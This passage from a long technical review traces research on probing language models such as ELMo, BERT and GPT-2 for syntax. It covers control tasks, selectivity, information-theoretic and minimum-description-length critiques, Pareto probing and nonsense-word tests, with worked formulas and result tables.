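Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors "encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics". The clearest evidence comes from semantic roles. ELMo's context-free vectors scored about the same on core roles as on the others, but adding context raised the score by 19 points for core roles, which depend closely on syntax, and by about 9 for the others. Context gave ELMo no improvement on pronouns whose meaning depends on understanding the situation, such as "they" in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy".

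The contrast is weaker for BERT-large, which the researchers added in a revision of the paper. Context improved its score on ordinary coreference by almost 16 points, slightly more than on dependency relations. The largest gain for either model was on real-world relations, which are supposed to require semantic reasoning. The researchers suspected that key words were enough to identify many of these relations, as "caused" is for cause and effect. When they gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, this alone produced more than 70 percent of ELMo's gain.

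They also tested how much of ELMo's advantage came from nearby words. A probe given only the context-free vectors of a word and its immediate neighbours closed 72 percent of the gap between those vectors and full ELMo, averaged over all the tasks. With two neighbours on each side, it closed 79 percent and matched ELMo on phrase types. A probe can therefore score well on a syntactic task even if the model doesn't represent the whole syntax tree.

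Two further comparisons favoured the trained model. When the researchers randomised the weights above ELMo's word vectors, the network kept less than 30 percent of ELMo's gain over the context-free vectors. On dependency relations, trained ELMo's score fell by only 7 points as the distance between a word and its parent grew from one word to eight, while the scores of the random network and the neighbour-only probes fell much faster. ELMo had evidently learned to carry some grammatical information over longer distances, though most of the gain in its average score came from nearby words.

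### The pipeline claim

Traditional language-processing systems tag parts of speech, then parse the sentence, then find names, semantic roles and coreference, with later steps building on earlier ones. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probes to test in two ways whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

One was to let the probe choose its layers. For each task, the probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers' vectors,

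$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The probe learns the scale $\gamma$ and the layer weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which are positive and add up to 1, along with its other parameters. The weighted average of the layer numbers, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is the task's *centre of gravity*. A high value means the probe relied mainly on higher layers.

The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the context-free word vectors. Each of the others sees one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, then the *expected layer* is

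$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a model with three layers scores 80 on a task from layer 0 alone, then 88, 92 and 94 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 8, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ 14, or about 1.6. The 80 points from layer 0 don't affect the result, and neither do the examples that the full model gets wrong.

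On both measures, Tenney and colleagues found the same order in the 24-layer BERT: parts of speech first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order. They wrote in the abstract that "the regions responsible for each step appear in the expected sequence", and placed name recognition between parsing and semantic roles. But the evidence on names was mixed, because many examples needed only the first layer, while the probe's learned weights were weakly skewed towards high layers.

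The order also comes from averaging widely spread results. For many tasks, the biggest improvements came somewhere in the first seven layers, which the researchers attributed to shortcuts that solve the easy examples. The learned weights were concentrated much higher, in layers 9 to 20. For real-world relations and the properties of participants, the weights were close to uniform, so those tasks had no clear location. The expected layer also depends on a dataset's mix of easy and hard examples, which complicates comparisons between tasks with different data.

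Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic-role probes had identified Toronto as the one getting "smoked". Tenney and colleagues described this as BERT revising an early decision using later information. But they had observed only that the probes' predictions changed from layer to layer, which doesn't establish that BERT used the role to decide what "toronto" referred to. They themselves warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", though they were less cautious in their title and abstract. Later re-tests cast doubt on the order itself.

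### Which layers transfer best

Liu and colleagues also compared layers on seventeen tasks. In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer most consistently gave the best results. In transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues tested how well each of ELMo's layers could predict neighbouring words, the task ELMo was trained on. The LSTM layers got better at this from bottom to top, while the transformer version showed no steady trend. Layers that were better at predicting words tended to be worse on the linguistic tasks. Liu and colleagues concluded that layers lose general information as they gain information specific to the training task. On this view, semantic information may appear in higher layers because it helps predict words, not because those layers exist to handle meaning. This would produce something like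 the pipeline order even if the model didn't process language in those stages.

They also found clear gaps in ELMo's knowledge of syntax. Their MLP probe scored 78.8 at naming the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. A small LSTM that read the sentence's vectors in order, followed by a linear layer, scored 85.0 with slightly fewer parameters. The researchers took this to mean that ELMo's vectors lacked the necessary information, because the probe did better when it was trained to combine information from across the sentence. This doesn't directly contradict Hewitt and Manning, since the missing information could be spread over the vectors of other words, but it makes it hard to argue that each word's vector contains its full place in the tree.

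Across nine tasks, the first layer of Liu and colleagues' untrained ELMo averaged 39 percent, against 79 for the trained version. This gap is much larger than Hewitt and Manning's 17 points, but the two studies used different tasks and baselines. Liu and colleagues randomised the word vectors along with everything above them, while Hewitt and Manning kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which makes theirs the more relevant baseline for syntax.

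### Attention heads that follow dependencies

Each transformer layer has several *attention heads*, and each head calculates its own weights between every two words. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether these weights follow grammatical relations. For each of the 144 heads in the 12-layer BERT, they took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction, so the test needed no trained probe. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for a baseline that always chose the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3 percent accuracy, compared with 51.7 percent for the baseline. No single head did well across all relations. The best scored 34.5 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and colleagues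 (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found the same pattern in the 24-layer BERT. Its best head for objects scored 86.4 percent, while the best head in a BERT with random weights scored 12.9 percent, so picking the best of several hundred heads can't explain the result. But when they built whole trees from a single head's weights, the trees were hardly better than a chain linking each word to the next.

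Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine all the attention heads. Using GloVe vectors for the words as well, it chose the correct parent for 77 percent of words. The same probe scored 30 percent with attention from a BERT whose weights were random except for its word and position vectors. A simpler network given only the GloVe vectors and the distance between words scored 58 percent, so part of the 77 percent came from information about which words tend to go together. Attention weights are closer to the model's own computation than a probe's output is, because they directly determine how a layer mixes its vectors. But Clark and colleagues cited evidence that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing a model's predictions, and they presented their results as findings about what BERT had learned rather than explanations of its output.

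### How the findings reached a wider audience

Manning, Clark, Hewitt and two colleagues (2020) combined the structural probe and the attention results in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They presented the results as a challenge to a long-standing view in linguistics that a system that learns to predict words would be little more than "a giant associational learning machine", useful for engineering but of no scientific interest. They argued that language models "learn major aspects of this structure, without any explicit supervision", and that this helped to explain why the models had improved performance on so many language tasks. They described the trees more cautiously than the 2019 abstract had, writing of an "approximate reconstruction".

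Stanford's own institute for human-centred AI went further in its 2020 article *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar*. The article opened with the chef sentence, compared BERT's learning with a child's, and quoted Manning calling the result "nothing short of miraculous". It said that BERT had learned sentence structure, which "in turn improved its ability to untangle the true meaning" of confusing sentences. The probes and attention scores gave good evidence that much of the structure could be decoded, but neither the structural probe nor the attention analysis had tested whether BERT used that structure to understand sentences better.

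## 2019–2021: Was the probe learning the task by itself?

Probes learn from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe memorised about individual words rather than anything the language model learned about grammar. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps distinguish the two, but it doesn't show how much a particular probe can memorise.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure whether a probe was learning the task by itself. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), uses a camera as an analogy. If we trained a network to name the objects in a camera's photographs, we wouldn't conclude that the camera had learned to recognise them.

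### How a control task works

A control task keeps the probe, the representations and the set of possible labels, but replaces the correct labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags to each distinct word in the vocabulary, drawing tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Every occurrence of a word then gets the same tag, so "run" might count as a preposition in both "to run" and "a run".

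These labels are random, so the language model can't have learned them during its training. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word and memorise the label it had in the probe's training sentences. The probe can do no better than chance on words that weren't in those sentences.

Dependency edges need a different procedure, because the correct answer is a position in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table uses invented random draws to show how both control tasks might label the example sentence from the first section.

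| Word | Real tag | Random tag | Real parent | Random rule | Parent under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | adverb | singular noun | running | last word | office |
| she | pronoun | adjective | running | itself | she |
| was | verb, past tense | adverb | running | first word | Soon |
| running | verb, -ing form | determiner | none (root) | itself | running |
| the | determiner | verb, past tense | office | last word | office |
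| office | singular noun | preposition | running | first word | Soon |

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. They reasoned that the more a probe can memorise, the less its accuracy necessarily reflects the linguistic properties of the representation.

### What probes on ELMo could memorise

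Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first LSTM layer, using 39,832 sentences. They compared linear probes with MLPs for tags. Their simplest probe for edges was *bilinear*, which means it scores a possible parent $j$ for word $i$ as $h_j^\top A h_i$, a weighted sum of products of numbers from the two words' vectors. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

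| Task and probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags, MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Tags, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edges, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
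| Edges, MLP with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |

On real tags, the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe. But it also got 92.8 percent of the random tags right, so its small advantage on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo holds information a linear probe can't reach. On edges, the MLP did slightly better with random rules than with real parse trees.

The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 without regularisation, but its results table lists 16.7 with dropout and 6.6 by default. The bilinear probe was still more selective than the MLP, but by much less than the text suggests.

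Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes from overfitting. It helped the bilinear probe, but it made the MLP tagger slightly more accurate and slightly less selective. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units worked much better for tagging. This lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags, but by 12 points on random tags.

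A high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so in the real task. Memorisation is a serious worry for tags, because a lookup table that ignores context already gets about 90 percent right. Memorising one answer per word wouldn't be enough to predict edges, because a word's parent depends on the rest of the sentence. But the MLP could still have found parents by combining word identities with positions, since it found 86.5 percent of them even from an untrained LSTM.

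Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' errors. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it had combined separate cues for plurals and for names into a distinction of its own. The linear probe made this mistake much less often, though it was worse at telling adjectives from nouns.

### Comparing ELMo's layers

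Liu and colleagues, among others, had found that probes predicted parts of speech better from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer might do better only because it is closer to the input, which makes the words easier to recognise. They ran the same probes on both layers and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. The scores for edges come from a separate set of runs and differ slightly from those above.

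| Representation | Tags, linear: accuracy | Tags, linear: selectivity | Edges, bilinear: accuracy | Edges, bilinear: selectivity | Edges, MLP: accuracy | Edges, MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

For part-of-speech tags, the first layer had higher accuracy, while the second had higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang wrote that the second layer's selectivity advantage held across all probes, but with the bilinear probe the first layer led on both measures.

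The reversal doesn't prove that the second layer represents grammar better. A layer can have higher selectivity just because words are harder to recognise from it, even if it carries no extra grammatical information. Hewitt acknowledges in his blog post that the result "merely reopens the question".

The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more informative. An MLP predicted real tags about equally well from ELMo's second layer (97.0 percent) and from the untrained LSTM (97.1), but it predicted random tags less accurately from the second layer (88.2) than from the untrained LSTM (95.5). Words were therefore harder to recognise in the second layer, so the MLP must have used something besides word identity to do as well there on real tags.

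### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction behind control tasks. They argued that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They defined what a representation $R$ encodes about a label $T$ as the *mutual information* between them:

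$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before we see the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. In their English data, a word's part of speech had an uncertainty of 3.61 bits.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information. If $S$ is a sentence and $f$ is any function of it, then

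$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it also gives every sentence different vectors. On this definition, we learn nothing about BERT in particular by asking whether it encodes syntax, and Pimentel and colleagues called the search for syntax in its vectors "nonsensical".

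Their definition also favours powerful probes. A probe's average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities, $q$, are from the true ones, $p$, and is never negative. A probe can therefore overestimate the remaining uncertainty but never underestimate it. The best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, and limiting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

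### How much BERT added to word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues still thought that probes needed a baseline. They replaced each word's BERT vector with a context-free fastText vector, rather than randomising the labels, and measured how much information this lost, which they called the *gain*. They tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best.

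For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8 percent. For dependency labels it won in all eleven, by 12.2 percent in English and by less than 5 percent in five of the others. The paper concluded that BERT's vectors didn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

The gains look small because these percentages are shares of the total uncertainty. In English, dependency labels had 4.48 bits of uncertainty. With fastText vectors, 1.00 bit remained, and with BERT, 0.45 remained, so BERT more than halved the remaining uncertainty.

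The six languages in which BERT did worse than fastText on parts of speech are a problem for the theory, because a true gain can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explained that their probes had too little training data to estimate the true probabilities closely enough. So even the strongest probes they could train partly measured how easy the information was to learn. They acknowledged that ease of extraction might be the better goal for probing, but left it to others to define.

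They also criticised control tasks directly for giving every word a single label, whereas in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters. Selectivity also penalises memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, including its vocabulary. On the mislabelled names, they pointed out that the more complex probes were more accurate overall, so choosing a selective probe would probably mean more errors in total.

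These are good reasons not to use selectivity as a measure of information. They matter less for Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's own training. A probe that memorises from its labels that "the" is a determiner has learned a correct fact about English, but it didn't get that fact from the language model.

### Replies to the objection

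Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction using the same theory. Substituting the definition of mutual information into the loss gives

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$H(T)$ doesn't depend on the representation or the probe, so a low loss can come from a representation rich in information or from a probe that has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

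Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that random labels and context-free baselines are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, because their errors have almost the same mathematical form. They trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, which gives little support for equivalence. They called this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion had similar correlations, also below 0.2. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's tasks the label depends on the word, which the representation usually encodes. Belinkov nevertheless accepts in a review that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

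Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the original critics, later changed the definition. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measured how much a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of labelled examples. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this quantity, so processing a sentence can make its grammar easier to extract. Processing can also make it harder to extract. With very few examples, learners given BERT's long vectors overfitted and did worse than learners that ignored the vectors and relied on how common each label was.

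In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrated the problem with an encrypted document. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the document is to decrypt. But the readable version is more useful, and a language model may do something similar to decryption when it turns a sentence into vectors. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing shouldn't try to estimate mutual information, and instead used *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract.

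### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.3 bits for 0.8.

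Bob doesn't have a trained probe, however, so the cost has to cover that too. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first block of tags without using a probe. Both of them then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on all the tags sent so far and continue until Bob has every tag. If there are $K$ possible tags and Alice splits the words into blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total length is

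$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{m-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Here $|B_1|$ is the number of words in the first block, $x_j$ is the vector of word $j$, and $y_j$ is its correct tag. The probability $q_{m-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ comes from the probe trained on the first $m-1$ blocks.

Suppose there are eight words and four possible tags. The first two tags take 2 bits each to encode, for a total of 4. A probe trained on those two words gives each of the next two correct tags a probability of 0.5, which adds 2 bits. After retraining on the first four words, it gives each of the last four correct tags a probability of 0.8, which adds about 1.3 bits. The total is 7.3 bits, compared with 16 without a probe.

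If the tags are random, training on the first two words doesn't help the probe predict the tags of the next two, so each of the first two blocks takes 4 bits. If some words then recur, the probe might give the correct tag for each of the last four words a probability of 0.5, which takes another 4 bits, for a total of 12. With enough further training, the probe might become equally accurate on real and random tags, but the code for random tags would still be longer because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

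Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data, using an MLP with two hidden layers.

| ELMo representation | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (thousands of bits) | Code length, random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

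The probe predicted random tags from the context-free vectors more accurately than real ones. Random tags depend only on the word, while real tags sometimes depend on context that these vectors lack. But the code for the random tags was 75 percent longer than the code for the real ones. When Voita and Titov changed the probe's size, the code was always shorter for real tags, even though accuracy on these vectors was higher for random tags in eight of ten settings. The first layer had a shorter code for the real tags than the second, which supports the original ranking of ELMo's layers.

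A second method, the *variational code*, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. On the model's first layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

Code length also gave a clearer comparison between trained and untrained networks. For semantic roles, Voita and Titov's probe scored 81.1 percent on ELMo's context-free vectors, 84.4 on an ELMo with random weights above those vectors, and 91.9 on the first layer of the trained model. Compared with the context-free vectors, the random network shortened the online code by only 4 percent and the trained one by 44 percent. For parts of speech, the random network shortened it by 36 percent and the trained one by 58, so much of the benefit of context on that task didn't require training.

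### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as a standard on its own. Choosing probes only for accuracy leads back to measuring the information in the sentence, while choosing only for simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which identify each word by a single 1 among zeros. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, and one-hot vectors make that as easy as possible to read.

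They therefore trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. They measured complexity in several ways, including how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels in its training data. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it is the representation's overall score.

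On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes on representations as basic as fastText or one-hot vectors beat those on BERT at every level of complexity. The researchers blamed the task, since a dictionary lookup scored between 83 and 87 percent in these languages, leaving little room for context to help.

They then tried full dependency parsing, where the probe must find each word's parent. The frontier scores for English were 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also led clearly in Basque and Finnish and by less in Turkish, but scored slightly below fastText in Marathi. BERT's advantage had seemed small partly because researchers had tested it on tasks that hardly needed context.

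### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtracted a baseline score, such as that of context-free word vectors, from a contextual representation's score. Hewitt and colleagues found that this can miss information that context adds. A representation that encoded part of speech only for words that can be more than one would score below the word vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous, even though it held exactly the information that context should supply.

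Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe the baseline vector $B$ together with the representation $\phi(X)$, and subtracting the score it gets with zeros in place of the representation:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The representation is then scored on what it adds to the word vector, and isn't penalized for leaving out what the word vector already provides.

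Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to re-examine ELMo's layers with linear probes. By ordinary subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors provided, and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. For dependency labels, the first layer's lead shrank from 0.18 bits to 0.13. Word identity explained part of the first layer's advantage, as Hewitt and Liang had argued, but not all of it. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, context-dependent information about parts of speech also lasted into much higher layers than ordinary subtraction had suggested.

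### What a control score measures

Hewitt and Liang had said that only the probe could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a transformer that predicts the next word. They used a linear probe, an MLP and a method without a separate classifier, in which they trained a sequence of vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself would produce the label. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random weights.

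| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

When GPT-2's weights changed, accuracy on random tags fell by 24 points for the MLP and by 67 for prompting, even though the methods stayed the same. This accuracy therefore measures how easily a method can recognise words in a particular representation, as well as how much the method can memorise.

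This changes which method looks best. On the random model, prompting barely beat always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to have learned the least by itself. Its selectivity on the trained model would suggest the opposite, because it was the lowest of any method, at about 20 points. Hewitt and Liang's data had already suggested that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe, because their linear probe's accuracy on random tags differed between ELMo's layers.

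### What the dispute settled

Selectivity remains useful for comparing two probes on the same representation. It is much less reliable for ranking layers or models, because a probe can recognise words more easily from some representations than from others. Belinkov adds that control tasks of this kind suit properties of words, but that it isn't clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

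The dispute also weakened two common inferences. Researchers could no longer conclude that a model encoded a property in a complex form just because an MLP slightly outperformed a linear probe. Nor could they conclude from a high tagging score alone that a model had learned grammar, because a capable probe could achieve most of that score using word identity.

The finding that training makes grammar easier to extract still held, even with simple probes. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a bilinear probe identified words' syntactic parents with accuracy 10 percentage points higher from ELMo's first layer than from an untrained LSTM. For parts of speech, a linear probe still reached 97.0 percent accuracy when its weight matrix was limited to rank 10, so that it could use only ten combinations of ELMo's numbers.

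*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposed a less arbitrary way to limit a probe, which was to give it the same form as the part of the model that would have to use the information. For syntax, the researchers chose an attention head, because attention is the only part of a transformer that combines information from several words. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree. The attention-head probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT's seventh layer, and far fewer from an untrained transformer. A more restricted version, inspired by the structural probe, extracted about 23 bits.

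BERT's attention heads could therefore recover most of the tree from the vectors they receive. But the researchers examined the attention weights these heads actually compute and found none that closely resembled a parse tree.

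## 2020–2022: Did syntactic probes measure syntax?

Control tasks test whether a probe has learned its task from the labels instead of from the language model, but not whether the information it gets from the model is syntax. In "the dog chased the ball", "dog" is the subject of "chased". It is also next to the verb, and dogs often chase balls, so a probe could use any of these facts to link the two words. Word distance and word meaning are *confounds* here because they correlate with syntax in ordinary text, so a probe can score well by relying on them.

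Starting in 2020, researchers tried to separate syntax from its confounds by changing the test sentences, how the probe learned, and the language model's training text.

### Nonsense words

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on this principle. They took pseudowords, one-syllable strings that look like English but mean nothing, from a database and kept only those that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. They used hand-written rules to add regular endings such as the plural "-s". They then took annotated sentences from blogs, emails and reviews and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords of the same grammatical form, leaving words such as "the" and "to" in place.

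This method might turn "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" into "The glorps to the brin are on the strem". The grammar is the same, so the dependency tree is too. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both versions of the test set. A probe that detects only syntax should do equally well on each, but both probes did worse on the nonsense version. One was the *perceptron probe*, a simple parser that learns the same kind of matrix as the structural probe. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. The probe still scored 20.4 points higher with BERT than with a context-free baseline, fastText vectors combined with each word's position.

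The other was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored by how well its predicted distances correlated with the true ones. A baseline for comparison ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53 percent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77 percent. GPT-2 ended up slightly below a chain linking each word to the next.

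These percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The baseline scores the same on both test sets, so BERT's correlation fell by only 0.041. That drop erased half of BERT's lead because the lead was small to begin with, so the result reflects the metric as much as it reflects BERT.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about BERT, writing only that the drop "may reflect a weakness of the syntactic probes". A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers didn't have enough pseudowords for that. Pseudowords also hardly ever appeared in BERT's training data, so their vectors may be unlike any that the probe had learned to handle. Part of the drop could therefore come from unfamiliar spelling rather than lack of meaning.

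They also objected that UUAS tests very little. It ignores edge direction and labels, so a sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-2}$ possible trees, or only 125 for five words. Some tree shapes are much more common than others, so a probe can get some edges right by guessing a common shape. If it also had to pick the root and give each of the four edges one of 36 labels, there would be $5 \times 125 \times 36^4$ possibilities, just over a billion.

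### One matrix, two rankings

The perceptron probe came from an earlier paper by an overlapping group. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, wanted to know whether the structural probe's unusual design had any advantage over ordinary parsing methods. The two probes differ only in what they minimise during training. The structural probe has to match the tree distance between every two words. The perceptron probe minimises

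$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j) \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $t$ is the annotated tree, $t'$ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence, and $d_B$ is the predicted distance. The expression compares the total predicted length of the annotated tree with that of the shortest possible tree, and is zero when the annotated tree is the shortest. The probe therefore has to place linked words near each other, but it doesn't have to predict that "chef" and "store" are three edges apart.

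The researchers tested the perceptron probe and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers recalculated the distances from each probe's predicted trees, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

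An 11-point gain from a change of training objective is large, given that training ELMo added 17 points over an untrained LSTM in Hewitt and Manning's experiments, which used other data. A UUAS score therefore can't measure how much syntax a model contains. The structural probe had underestimated what a linear transformation could recover from BERT, while the results on nonsense words suggested that part of what such probes recover isn't syntax.

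Researchers also have to choose how to annotate the trees. In the trees Hewitt and Manning used for "ran to the store", "to" is a child of "ran" and the parent of "store". Universal Dependencies, a scheme designed to work across languages, links "store" directly to "ran" and makes "to" a child of "store". Its surface-syntactic variant makes "to" the parent again. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues probed BERT and ELMo for both Universal Dependencies schemes in 13 languages. The probes recovered the standard scheme better overall, but the size of the difference varied between languages and layers and correlated with differences in tree shape. This correlation makes it hard to tell whether the models represent one analysis of grammar or whether one scheme's trees are easier for the probe to recover.

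### Models trained on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tried to remove syntax from the language model's own training data. They trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence randomly reordered. A model can still learn from such text which words tend to occur together, but it should learn little about how English arranges them. For other versions, they kept runs of two, three or four words intact and shuffled the runs. They trained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its text contained no real sentences. They then probed every model on normal sentences.

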